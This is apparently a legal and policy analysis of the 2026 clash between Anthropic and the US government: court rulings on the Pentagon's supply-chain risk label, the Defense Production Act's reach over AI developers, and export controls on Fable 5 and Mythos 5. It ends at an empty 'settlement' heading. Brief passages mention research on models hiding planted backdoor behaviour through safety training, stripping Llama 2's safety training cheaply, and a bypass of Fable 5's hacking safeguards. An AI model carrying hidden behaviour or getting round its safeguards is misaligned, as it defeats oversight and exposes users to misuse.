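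The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process normally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government labels it a danger and takes away its right to compete for contracts. Anthropic received neither. Lin thought a hearing would have mattered, because Michael's memorandum rested on a misunderstanding of the technology. Michael had feared that Anthropic could shut down or change Claude in the middle of an operation, but the company cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Each new version is a separate model, which the department and its cloud providers test before use.

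**Administrative law.** The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to order contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. Lin ruled that the company did not fit the definition in § 3252. She read it as covering covert acts by an adversary, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. Hegseth had declared less intrusive measures unavailable but discussed none, either in that declaration or in the six identical letters he sent to Congress. The department's regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was then negotiating the contract, provided it instead.

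She found the stated reasons implausible as well. Michael wrote his assessment one business day after Hegseth publicly announced the result. On 17 March he swore that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, but his second sworn declaration, a week later, dropped this claim and dealt only with the risk from model updates. Officials were also discussing sensitive work on Mythos with Anthropic, which they were unlikely to do with a company they suspected of sabotage.

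A federal statute bars agencies from imposing sanctions without legal authority. Judge Lin ruled against the Pentagon and eight other agencies that had cut off Claude, including the Treasury, the State Department and the Energy Department. Five others, including NASA and the Commerce Department, won on this claim because they had taken only interim steps.

Lin rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers argument that the president had no authority to tell agencies to stop using its products, saying the company had not shown that he had clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. A president might therefore be able to give a similar order for reasons unrelated to speech.

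### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

The appeals court in Washington had been less sympathetic to Anthropic from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. The court compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing military procurement during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary in a database of civil rights litigation. In the same order, the court acknowledged "novel and difficult questions" and asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

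That question was central to the argument in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as worrying that the model "might not work in ways the government wants" and Judge Neomi Rao as calling it "a fundamental black box". President Trump appointed both judges.

The D.C. Circuit ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a risk covered by the 2018 law, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority considered it the secretary's job to balance the risks from a new technology.

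Some of the disagreement with Lin comes from differences between the statutes. Section 3252 requires an adversary, but § 4713 covers manipulation by "any person", so a court can uphold a designation under § 4713 without finding that Anthropic was an adversary. Even so, the majority read the law broadly. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its decision and that Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

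The two courts also disagreed about the facts that mattered. Lin emphasized that Anthropic could not alter a deployed model and that the Pentagon could test a new one before installing it. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic's influence over its models was itself a security risk. These positions are partly compatible, because Anthropic cannot control a model inside the Pentagon's systems but does train the next one, and nobody can fully predict a model's behaviour from tests. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that a model could keep a deliberately planted behaviour hidden through standard safety training. That supports the majority's concern, but the concern applies equally to every other developer, as the government conceded before Lin.

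On the First Amendment, the majority held that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms, not from its speech (reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). There is evidence for this view. On 24 February, two days before Amodei publicly refused the terms, Hegseth tied the penalty to a deadline for accepting them. Lin had answered that the threat came only after weeks of press coverage. The officials probably had both motives, so it is hard to say what they would have done to a company that refused privately.

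Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented. At the May argument, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach". The Clearinghouse summary says she argued that Anthropic did fall within the 2018 law's definition of a supply-chain risk. This is almost certainly a slip for "did not", since she would have had little reason to dissent on that ground if she thought the definition fit.

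Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full court. It argues that the majority's rule gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. In August the D.C. Circuit had required advance notice for Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had placed on a public list of Chinese military companies. But the 2018 law has an exception for urgent cases, which the Pentagon used against Anthropic.

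Full-court rehearings are rare. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) still considers one likely because the full court has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. The judges had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

The September ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own supply chain under § 4713. It did not decide whether the president could lawfully ban Anthropic from the entire government or whether Hegseth could order contractors to boycott it. Lin ruled against both measures. The difference between the Pentagon exclusion and these broader measures is worth a great deal of money to Anthropic, because most of its potential customers don't need to put Claude in a military system.

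### The argument for each side

The Pentagon's case begins with the principle that elected leaders and the officers under them should make military decisions because they, unlike a software company, answer to the public for the use of force. Congress and the courts already set legal limits. If each supplier added its own, a commander would have to know which company's rules applied to which tool, and might have to ask for an exception during an attack. The problem would grow as the military relied more on AI and found it harder to replace a model quickly.

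Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, makes this argument while accepting that courts should review national security claims. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he agrees that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects to a vendor that stays in a critical system while it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". The Pentagon can't solve this just by ending its own contract, because other contractors also supply it with products that contain Claude. Government lawyers gave that as a reason for the designation, although it did not appear in Michael's memorandum.

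Anthropic replies that it asked for a limit on what it sold, not control over operations. Suppliers often restrict how customers may use a product, and a buyer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. Anthropic could not enforce its limits anyway, and it offered to help with a transition. The government could have ended the agreement, bought from a rival and told its contractors not to put Claude into particular systems, but on this argument it could not use a law against sabotage to drive away the company's other customers.

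Just Security similarly argues that courts would have strong reasons to defer if the department had concluded that Claude was unsuitable for sensitive military settings, but much less reason to defer to a security label used as punishment. The evidence supports Anthropic's objection to the breadth of the February measures, which the government largely stopped defending. The narrower exclusion from military systems is harder to judge. A department may reasonably doubt a supplier that opposes some of its plans, even if the supplier has never done anything underhand. But if that doubt is enough for a designation, the department could designate almost any supplier that bargains hard.

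The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that backed Anthropic in court, makes this complaint in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The First Amendment holding leaves companies more exposed. If refusing contract terms is not speech, a company punished for refusing must rely on procurement law for protection, and the court interpreted that law in the government's favour in its September ruling.

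### What the pressure achieved

Anthropic's competitors accepted the clause. xAI reportedly did so for classified work shortly before Hegseth met Amodei, so Hegseth had some basis for saying he had other vendors. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified systems within hours of the measures against Anthropic. Google reportedly followed in April, and the eight-company announcement of 1 May used the phrase "lawful operational use".

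OpenAI published parts of its contract, which allows "all lawful purposes" but also mentions the uses that concerned Anthropic. The Pentagon may not use OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI negotiated an amendment saying the department would not intentionally use its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data. OpenAI also runs the models on its own cloud service with its own safety filters, and says the contract holds the department to the legal standards in force at signing.

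Outsiders can't check the details that determine how much these terms restrict the Pentagon. The weapons clause prohibits only what other rules already prohibit. The surveillance clause is firmer, but its reach depends on how "intentionally" and "consistent with applicable laws" are interpreted. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's arrangement as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. He was writing about a competitor on the day Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer, before OpenAI amended its agreement.

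Google's agreement, as *The Information* described it in April, has weaker written restrictions. It states that the model is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to control or veto lawful government decisions. Together, the contracts suggest that officials would accept wording about surveillance and weapons as long as the government kept the final say on what was lawful.

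It is less clear that punishing Anthropic caused the others to agree. xAI had accepted before the penalty, and OpenAI was already negotiating. Both also stood to gain business from Anthropic's exclusion. The designation may have had more influence on Google, which signed two months later, and on smaller contractors with less money for lawyers. It also produced some resistance. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and OpenAI itself said publicly that the government should not have designated Anthropic.

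Anthropic kept both limits. The threat failed partly because the company cared so much about them, and perhaps also because it doubted that such a broad penalty would survive in court. The government's later arguments made the threat look even weaker, since a threat gives a company a reason to comply only if complying prevents the penalty. The government's lawyers said that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract allowed, which Lin took as a concession that signing would not have spared the company.

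The government remained interested in Anthropic's best model despite the dispute. On 7 April, after briefing senior officials, the company announced that it would make Mythos available for defensive cybersecurity. Ten days later Amodei discussed possible cooperation at the White House, and news outlets reported that the NSA and NASA were starting to use the model. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, and earlier that month Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche had called the D.C. Circuit's refusal to suspend the designation "a resounding victory for military readiness", Fox News reported.

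The measures against contractors also fared badly. Lin's March injunction stopped Hegseth's general boycott within a month, and a separate Air Force order telling contractors to remove Anthropic products was suspended. Anthropic still suffered some commercial damage, because contractors had begun looking for replacements before the injunction, and a company that has rebuilt its product around another model has little reason to switch back.

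### Writing the clause into every contract

A standard purchasing rule could give the government much of what it wanted from Anthropic without targeting a particular company. In March 2026 the General Services Administration proposed a clause for the schedule of pre-negotiated contracts through which agencies buy commercial products. The clause would give the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. If regulators extended similar terms to all federal AI contracts, a developer could no longer sell to civilian agencies on its own conditions while refusing the military's.

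The draft also goes further than the clause Hegseth demanded, because it would bar an AI system from refusing requests based on the vendor's own discretionary policies. Anthropic's limits for the Pentagon existed only in a contract, but developers also train commercial models to decline some requests, including questions about dangerous germs. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Under the proposed clause, such refusals could put a vendor in breach of contract, so developers might have to build a separate model for government customers or weaken their existing model's safeguards.

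A general rule would be easier to defend in court than the February measures because it would apply to every bidder, and companies would know the terms before they bid. Lin accepted that the government can choose its suppliers. A developer that turned down a published condition would struggle to show that officials were retaliating for something it had said. It would lose the federal market but keep its private customers, including the defence contractors that Hegseth had tried to take away.

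The rule would also limit the government's freedom to negotiate. In the talks with OpenAI, officials could trade wording on surveillance for a quick agreement. A fixed clause would leave less room for that, and if the maker of the best model refused to sign, agencies would have to do without the model or find an exception.

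## The Defense Production Act and the power to compel

The Defense Production Act lets officials place orders that a company must accept, so a developer can't avoid them by giving up federal business. Purchasing rules, by contrast, bind only companies that want to sell to the government.

Congress passed the Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, to move steel, aluminium and factory time from civilian to military production. It originally had seven parts, called titles. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let four of them expire in 1953, including those that let the government requisition property and control prices and wages. Titles I, III and VII remain.

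### What the remaining titles allow

Title I of the Act lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and perform them ahead of all other work, according to the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*. He can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence.

To give an order priority, a Pentagon buyer marks it as rated. The supplier must then fill it before any unrated order and place rated orders with its own suppliers. The Act protects the supplier from claims by civilian customers whose deliveries are late as a result. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a large developer, but the government can also ask a court for an injunction, and an executive who defies one risks being held in contempt.

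The Pentagon rates hundreds of thousands of orders a year, but allocation is much rarer. Officials used allocation in the Korean War to ration copper and aluminium between military and civilian factories. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites research by James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who found that presidents had barely used the power since. To control a material's general distribution in the civilian market, the president must also find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without causing real hardship.

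Under Title III, the government uses loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to fund companies that expand production. In October 2026 the administration announced up to $150 million for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). The Congressional Research Service explains in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) that the fund behind these payments can carry over no more than $750 million from year to year. This much money would hardly sway a frontier developer that raises tens of billions privately, though it might matter to a small maker of power equipment or chip components.

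Title VII lets officials demand information from industry, with criminal penalties for refusing. It also allows voluntary agreements, in which competitors cooperate on a national defence need under government supervision and gain a legal defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would meet the need. AI developers that want to coordinate their security or testing but fear an antitrust suit could ask for such an agreement.

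### A law with a short life

The latest extension keeps the Act in force until 11 December 2026. A seven-year renewal from 2018 ran out in autumn 2025, and the Act lapsed during October and November. Congress revived it until 30 January 2026, then extended it to 30 September in the annual defence act. A stopgap spending law then set the current December date without changing the Act's powers (Congressional Record, 2026). *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026) reports that the president signed that law on 2 September.

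Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* says that during a lapse, agencies can't issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing unrated ones, though they can arguably still place rated orders under contracts that already carry a rating. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), a few provisions never expire, including those on voluntary agreements and the liability shield, but the powers to compel and to demand information are not among them.

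Short renewals give Congress influence over how presidents use the Act. The day after Hegseth threatened Anthropic with it, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that turning the Act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). In April a House committee voted 41-0 for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031 but allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. By mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill.

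The new condition might restrain a president less than it appears to, because presidents can declare national emergencies on their own authority and dozens are in force at any time. But the declaration would at least be public, and a court could examine it.

### The 2023 reporting order

President Biden first applied the Act to AI developers on 30 October 2023, in Executive Order 14110. He used only the information power in Title VII. The order told companies to report their plans for training the largest models, how they protected the training process and the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and the results of safety tests. These included red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something harmful.

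Until the Commerce Department set its own thresholds, the order covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Companies also had to disclose the location and computing power of any cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster of that size would reach the general threshold in about twelve days at full theoretical speed. Real training runs get perhaps 40 per cent of that speed, so it would need about a month.

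In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Act to make AI developers report to the government. That September the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, which it expected to affect no more than fifteen companies. The Act lets the government keep the information it collects confidential, and officials never published the companies' answers. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the reports revealed a danger or changed a decision.

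Republican critics called the order an overreach, arguing that Congress had written the Act to secure wartime supplies and that Biden was using it to regulate a commercial technology without new legislation. Supporters replied that the Commerce Department had long used the same power to survey defence industries, and that officials could hardly plan for a technology they knew nothing about. The critics had a stronger case against recurring safety reports, which look like regulation, than against a single survey of who owned large computing clusters. No developer sued, so no court ruled on whether the Act authorised the order.

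The party's 2024 platform promised repeal, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finished its rule. He didn't need Congress to do it, and a later president could bring back the reports just as easily while the Act is in force. The reports were a light burden on developers compared with what Hegseth demanded a year later, because developers had to disclose what they were doing but could still choose what to build and whom to sell it to.

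### Could the Act have reached Claude?

Hegseth's threat almost certainly relied on Title I. Nobody published a draft order, so the analysis must start from his warning to Anthropic that he might use the Act to obtain Claude without the company's usage restrictions.

Anthropic would have struggled to argue that the Act doesn't cover software. Title I applies to "services" as well as materials, and agencies regularly use priority ratings to buy software and information technology. Biden's order also gave the government a precedent for applying the Act to AI developers, although that order relied on a different title. If the Pentagon had only wanted Anthropic to process its requests to Claude before those of other customers, it would have had a strong legal case.

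But the Pentagon already had access to Claude and wanted different terms. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* forbids a supplier to impose different terms on a rated order than on comparable unrated ones. This protects the government from getting a worse deal than other customers, but doesn't obviously entitle it to a better one. A supplier may also reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019). Anthropic allowed no customer to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

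But that exception applies only "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the Commerce Department could have ordered Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic would have argued that a regulation can't give officials a power that Congress never granted. It could also have said that it had never sold Claude without limits. The government would have replied that the model was the same and only the paperwork differed.

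Alternatively, officials could have used the allocation power, which lets the president set "such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of this language slightly favours the government, although he quotes another lawyer, Charlie Bullock, who says neither side has "a slam dunk". The facts of the dispute weaken the government's case. Allocation is a way to share out something scarce, and Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had many other vendors. Electronic copies of Claude aren't scarce either, though the computers that run it may be.

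### Retraining the model

An order to retrain Claude would have been harder to defend. Jones Walker described Hegseth's threat as an attempt to make a company redesign its product's safety architecture. But according to the undisputed account in the order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth asked for Claude without restrictions that existed only in a contract, which supports a narrower reading. The distinction might not have lasted, because if the Pentagon had won the right to any lawful use and the model still refused some requests, officials would probably have asked for a version that complied.

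By default, suppliers can reject a rated order for an item they don't supply or a service they don't perform. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have nevertheless taken the view that the government can use the Act to make a company accept a contract for something it doesn't normally produce. Baker objects that Congress would have clearly stated such a power if it had meant to grant it. Courts also tend to distrust claims of vast power based on vague statutes, and Rozenshtein points out that the Supreme Court had recently used this principle against the president's emergency tariffs.

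In March 2020 President Trump invoked the Act to make General Motors produce ventilators, which the carmaker had never sold. GM was already preparing to build them with a specialist manufacturer, and it accepted a contract worth almost $500 million. The case is a limited precedent for compelling companies to make new products, because GM cooperated and no judge had to decide whether the government could have forced an unwilling company.

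The Act's text gives the government some support for ordering retraining, because its definition of services includes developing a critical technology. The government would be in a stronger position than the FBI was in 2016, when it tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old and general law that lets courts issue orders to support their other powers. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request, and the bureau dropped a better-known case in California after finding another way into the phone. The Defense Production Act expressly grants a power to compel, but nobody knows whether that power covers forcing a company to build something it considers harmful.

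### Payment and free speech

The government pays for rated orders under the Act, but suppliers can't charge more than they would for comparable work. The eCFR's *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* contains a similar rule for allocation orders. A developer would therefore get its usual price for access to a model, with nothing extra if customers left in protest or researchers resigned, and those losses could easily exceed the value of the contract.

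The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property, so a developer would have a good claim if officials copied its model weights and gave them to a rival. Recovering indirect losses is much harder. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Court denied compensation to a customer that lost a profitable contract to buy steel when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output during the First World War. The Court reasoned that the government had taken only the steel, not the customer's contract.

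A developer could also argue that compelled retraining is compelled speech. Anthropic publishes a document describing the values and character it tries to give Claude, so it could say that the model's answers express its editorial choices. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some decisions about what to show on a social media platform are protected expression. In 2023, the Court ruled that Colorado could not force a web designer to create wedding sites for same-sex couples against her beliefs.

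The government would answer that it was buying a tool for its own use. Nobody would take a classified targeting report as Anthropic's opinion. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Court let Congress withhold federal money from universities whose law schools excluded military recruiters, partly because hosting a recruiter doesn't express agreement with the military. Several justices in *Moody* also doubted that First Amendment protection covers everything an algorithm does. The free-speech claim seems weak against an order that only removed contract terms, but it would be considerably stronger if officials dictated which values Anthropic had to train into a model.

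### Essential and dangerous at once

Hegseth never issued an order. Lawfare observed that the administration had apparently dropped the idea by the 27 February deadline in favour of the supply-chain designation. An order would have carried an immediate legal risk, because Anthropic could have complied under protest and asked a judge to block it within days. The designation began to hurt the company's business before any court had ruled.

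The abandoned threat to use the Act later helped Anthropic, because Judge Lin cited it as evidence that officials didn't really fear sabotage. By using the Act, officials would have been treating the company as essential to national security, not as a danger to it.

The two positions can be compatible, since the military may depend on a supplier because its product is so good and worry about that supplier for the same reason. But a government that feared hidden sabotage would be unlikely to force the suspected saboteur to keep supplying its classified networks, and it would be reckless to have that company retrain the model. The contradiction is less serious if the government feared only that Anthropic might object to some missions, but such objections are very different from the sabotage the designation was meant to prevent.

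Baker has observed that the possibility that officials will use a power can be enough to get results through consultation. Legal uncertainty can help the government, since a cautious company may settle rather than find out what the Act allows.

### Taking over the company

Outright nationalization would replace a company's owners instead of giving them orders. The main precedent dates from April 1952, during the Korean War, when steelworkers were about to strike and President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills to keep them running. The Supreme Court ruled 6-3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that the president had no power to do this without authority from Congress, even in wartime.

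The Defense Production Act, then less than two years old, still contained a title on requisitioning property, but Truman's lawyers called the requisition procedure too slow and cumbersome for the crisis. Congress let that title expire the following year, which strengthens the case against a presidential seizure of an AI laboratory today. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in an influential concurrence that a president's power is greatest when he acts with Congress's approval and weakest when he acts against its wishes. A developer would argue that Congress put a seizure in the weakest category by letting the requisition power lapse.

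Congress could authorize a takeover itself. President Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917 under a wartime statute, and Congress then passed a law to pay the owners. Compensation would be a serious obstacle to taking over AI companies, because investors valued Anthropic alone at $380 billion in February 2026. Congress might pay less if the threat of a takeover had already lowered the companies' market value, but the owners would contest the lower payment in court.

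### What an order can't hold in place

A court can order a company to hand over a copy of a model, and officials can check that they received it. Officials can also direct a cloud provider to reserve computers for the Pentagon. Getting the next model is harder, because researchers have to build it. Title I's priority power excludes "contracts of employment", and the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on involuntary servitude would stop the government from making researchers stay.

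jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a frontier laboratory, notes that a surprising number of core researchers already have tens of millions of dollars, so they could afford to leave, and that California law lets them join a competitor at once. They would take with them knowledge that is often unwritten, such as which experimental results to trust. In an invented scenario, jhallard describes how a compelled retraining might first slow work down, as people stop staying late and document everything to protect themselves, and then lead senior safety researchers to resign.

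The scenario assumes that staff side with management, but they may not. Most of the scientists on the Manhattan Project worked for the government willingly, and some AI researchers would welcome defence work. An older model is also good enough for many military tasks, as the essay concedes.

Officials also might not need the original staff if they only wanted to remove refusals. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues stripped most of the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 model for less than $200, using one graphics processor. Another contractor with Claude's weights and the right to alter them could try the same. But the copy would soon be out of date. In jhallard's scenario, a model obtained this way falls behind the frontier within three months.

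Resignations could weaken the legal basis for an order. Title I lets the president force a contract only on a company he finds "capable" of performing it. Courts would give his finding considerable weight, but a developer whose specialists had left could argue, perhaps correctly, that it no longer had the expertise to do the work.

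## Export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models before most of the bargaining took place, whereas Hegseth only threatened to use the Defense Production Act. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of its strongest model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had extra safeguards against misuse in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the department put both under export controls, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days.

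### What the order forbade

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order in a letter to Amodei. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints a Bloomberg report that quotes the letter. Anthropic would need an individual licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of either model to any destination abroad, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

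In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident (green card holder). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If Anthropic let a French engineer on a work visa work with the model's weights in San Francisco, the law would treat it as sending the weights to France.

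The rule exists because a foreign government can acquire a technology by recruiting someone who works with it. It is a heavy burden for an AI laboratory with staff from many countries. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the rule could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Lutnick took two weeks to exempt Anthropic's foreign employees, and did so only for Mythos 5.

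### Why everyone lost access

The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but they lost access because Anthropic could not distinguish them from other users. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

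An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but not the user's citizenship. Many requests don't come from a person logging in. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that they also come through other companies' products, internal tools and automated agents. An American bank might have one Anthropic account used by employees of thirty nationalities. With a few months' notice, Anthropic could perhaps have limited the models to corporate customers that vouched for their staff. But it had one evening and faced criminal penalties for getting it wrong, so the only safe course was to turn the models off. Older Claude models stayed available.

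Customers had little protection. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that standard plans for supplier failure had not allowed for a legally required shutdown that the supplier could not fix. Spencer Fane adds that the 18-day outage was longer than those for which contracts usually give credits, but shorter than those that let a customer leave.

### Three accounts of the cause

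Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic and the government disagree about how serious this was, and it remains unclear what officials asked the company to do before they sent the letter.

Anthropic said on 12 June that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It called the finding narrow and said the order was probably a "misunderstanding". Anthropic reported on 30 June, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that several less capable models, including some from competitors, could reproduce the results.

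Commerce Department officials have said little about the evidence. At a House hearing in July, a Democratic congresswoman asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), about a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the report, but said of the order, "It wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) carries out such assessments.

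Other officials gave more detail through the press and social media. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had first "tried to get Anthropic to pause" the release. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said officials had asked the company to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that it had refused. Politico also reported requests that Anthropic pull Fable voluntarily, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

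If Sacks is right, the order followed a failed attempt to persuade Anthropic, which had a chance to avoid it. Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to find out whether this was so. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) asks when officials first raised their concern, whether they requested a voluntary pause, and whether the company had seen the evidence.

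### How one letter can impose a licence requirement

BIS usually controls an item by publishing a rule that lists it and the destinations for which exporters need a licence. It can also require a licence by writing privately to one company. One regulation allows BIS to inform an exporter "individually by specific notice" that certain exports need a licence because there is an "unacceptable risk" of their use by, or diversion to, military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. BIS can send one without public consultation, and had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

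The regulation requires BIS to rely on that kind of risk, but doesn't require it to show the company its evidence. Lutnick cited the regulation but gave no supporting facts. Kessler told the House committee that these letters also don't need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that normally goes with a licensing decision.

Lutnick also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The four members of Congress asked whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they believe the section requires.

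Both authorities fit the order awkwardly. The military-intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreign person, including Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls that combination unprecedented. The government could argue that a narrower order would have been easy to evade, because a Chinese agency can buy access through a front company anywhere. Lutnick did not make this argument in the letter.

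It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export law, and Mayer Brown says companies have widely relied on those opinions. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

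Commerce could reply that access gradually gives away the model. A foreign laboratory can ask Claude huge numbers of questions and train its own system on the answers, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review finds the reply weak, because the deemed-export rule excludes ordinary compiled programs even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from them. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers may themselves be controlled technology, because they contain information needed to build or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. That might justify blocking those answers, but it is a poor reason to cut off foreign users who want help with ordinary tasks such as spreadsheets.

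Anthropic might have claimed an exemption for software that its owner has already distributed widely, but it would have been awkward to do so while also arguing that users never receive the model.

### What a court could review

The Administrative Procedure Act lets a judge strike down a decision that officials failed to explain or that the evidence doesn't support. Judge Lin relied partly on that law when she ruled against the Pentagon. Export controls are different because the Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's functions under it from the procedure act's sections on rulemaking and judicial review. The 1979 export law had a similar exemption from judicial review.

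A company can still bring a constitutional claim, such as retaliation for speech. It can also argue that officials plainly went beyond the powers Congress gave them, but courts rarely accept this. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared such a claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football. The Act guarantees a hearing before the government imposes a civil fine, but a company would have to break the order first to get that hearing.

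While Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued. Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The department withdrew the order a week later, so there was little left for the judge to block.

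### The settlement

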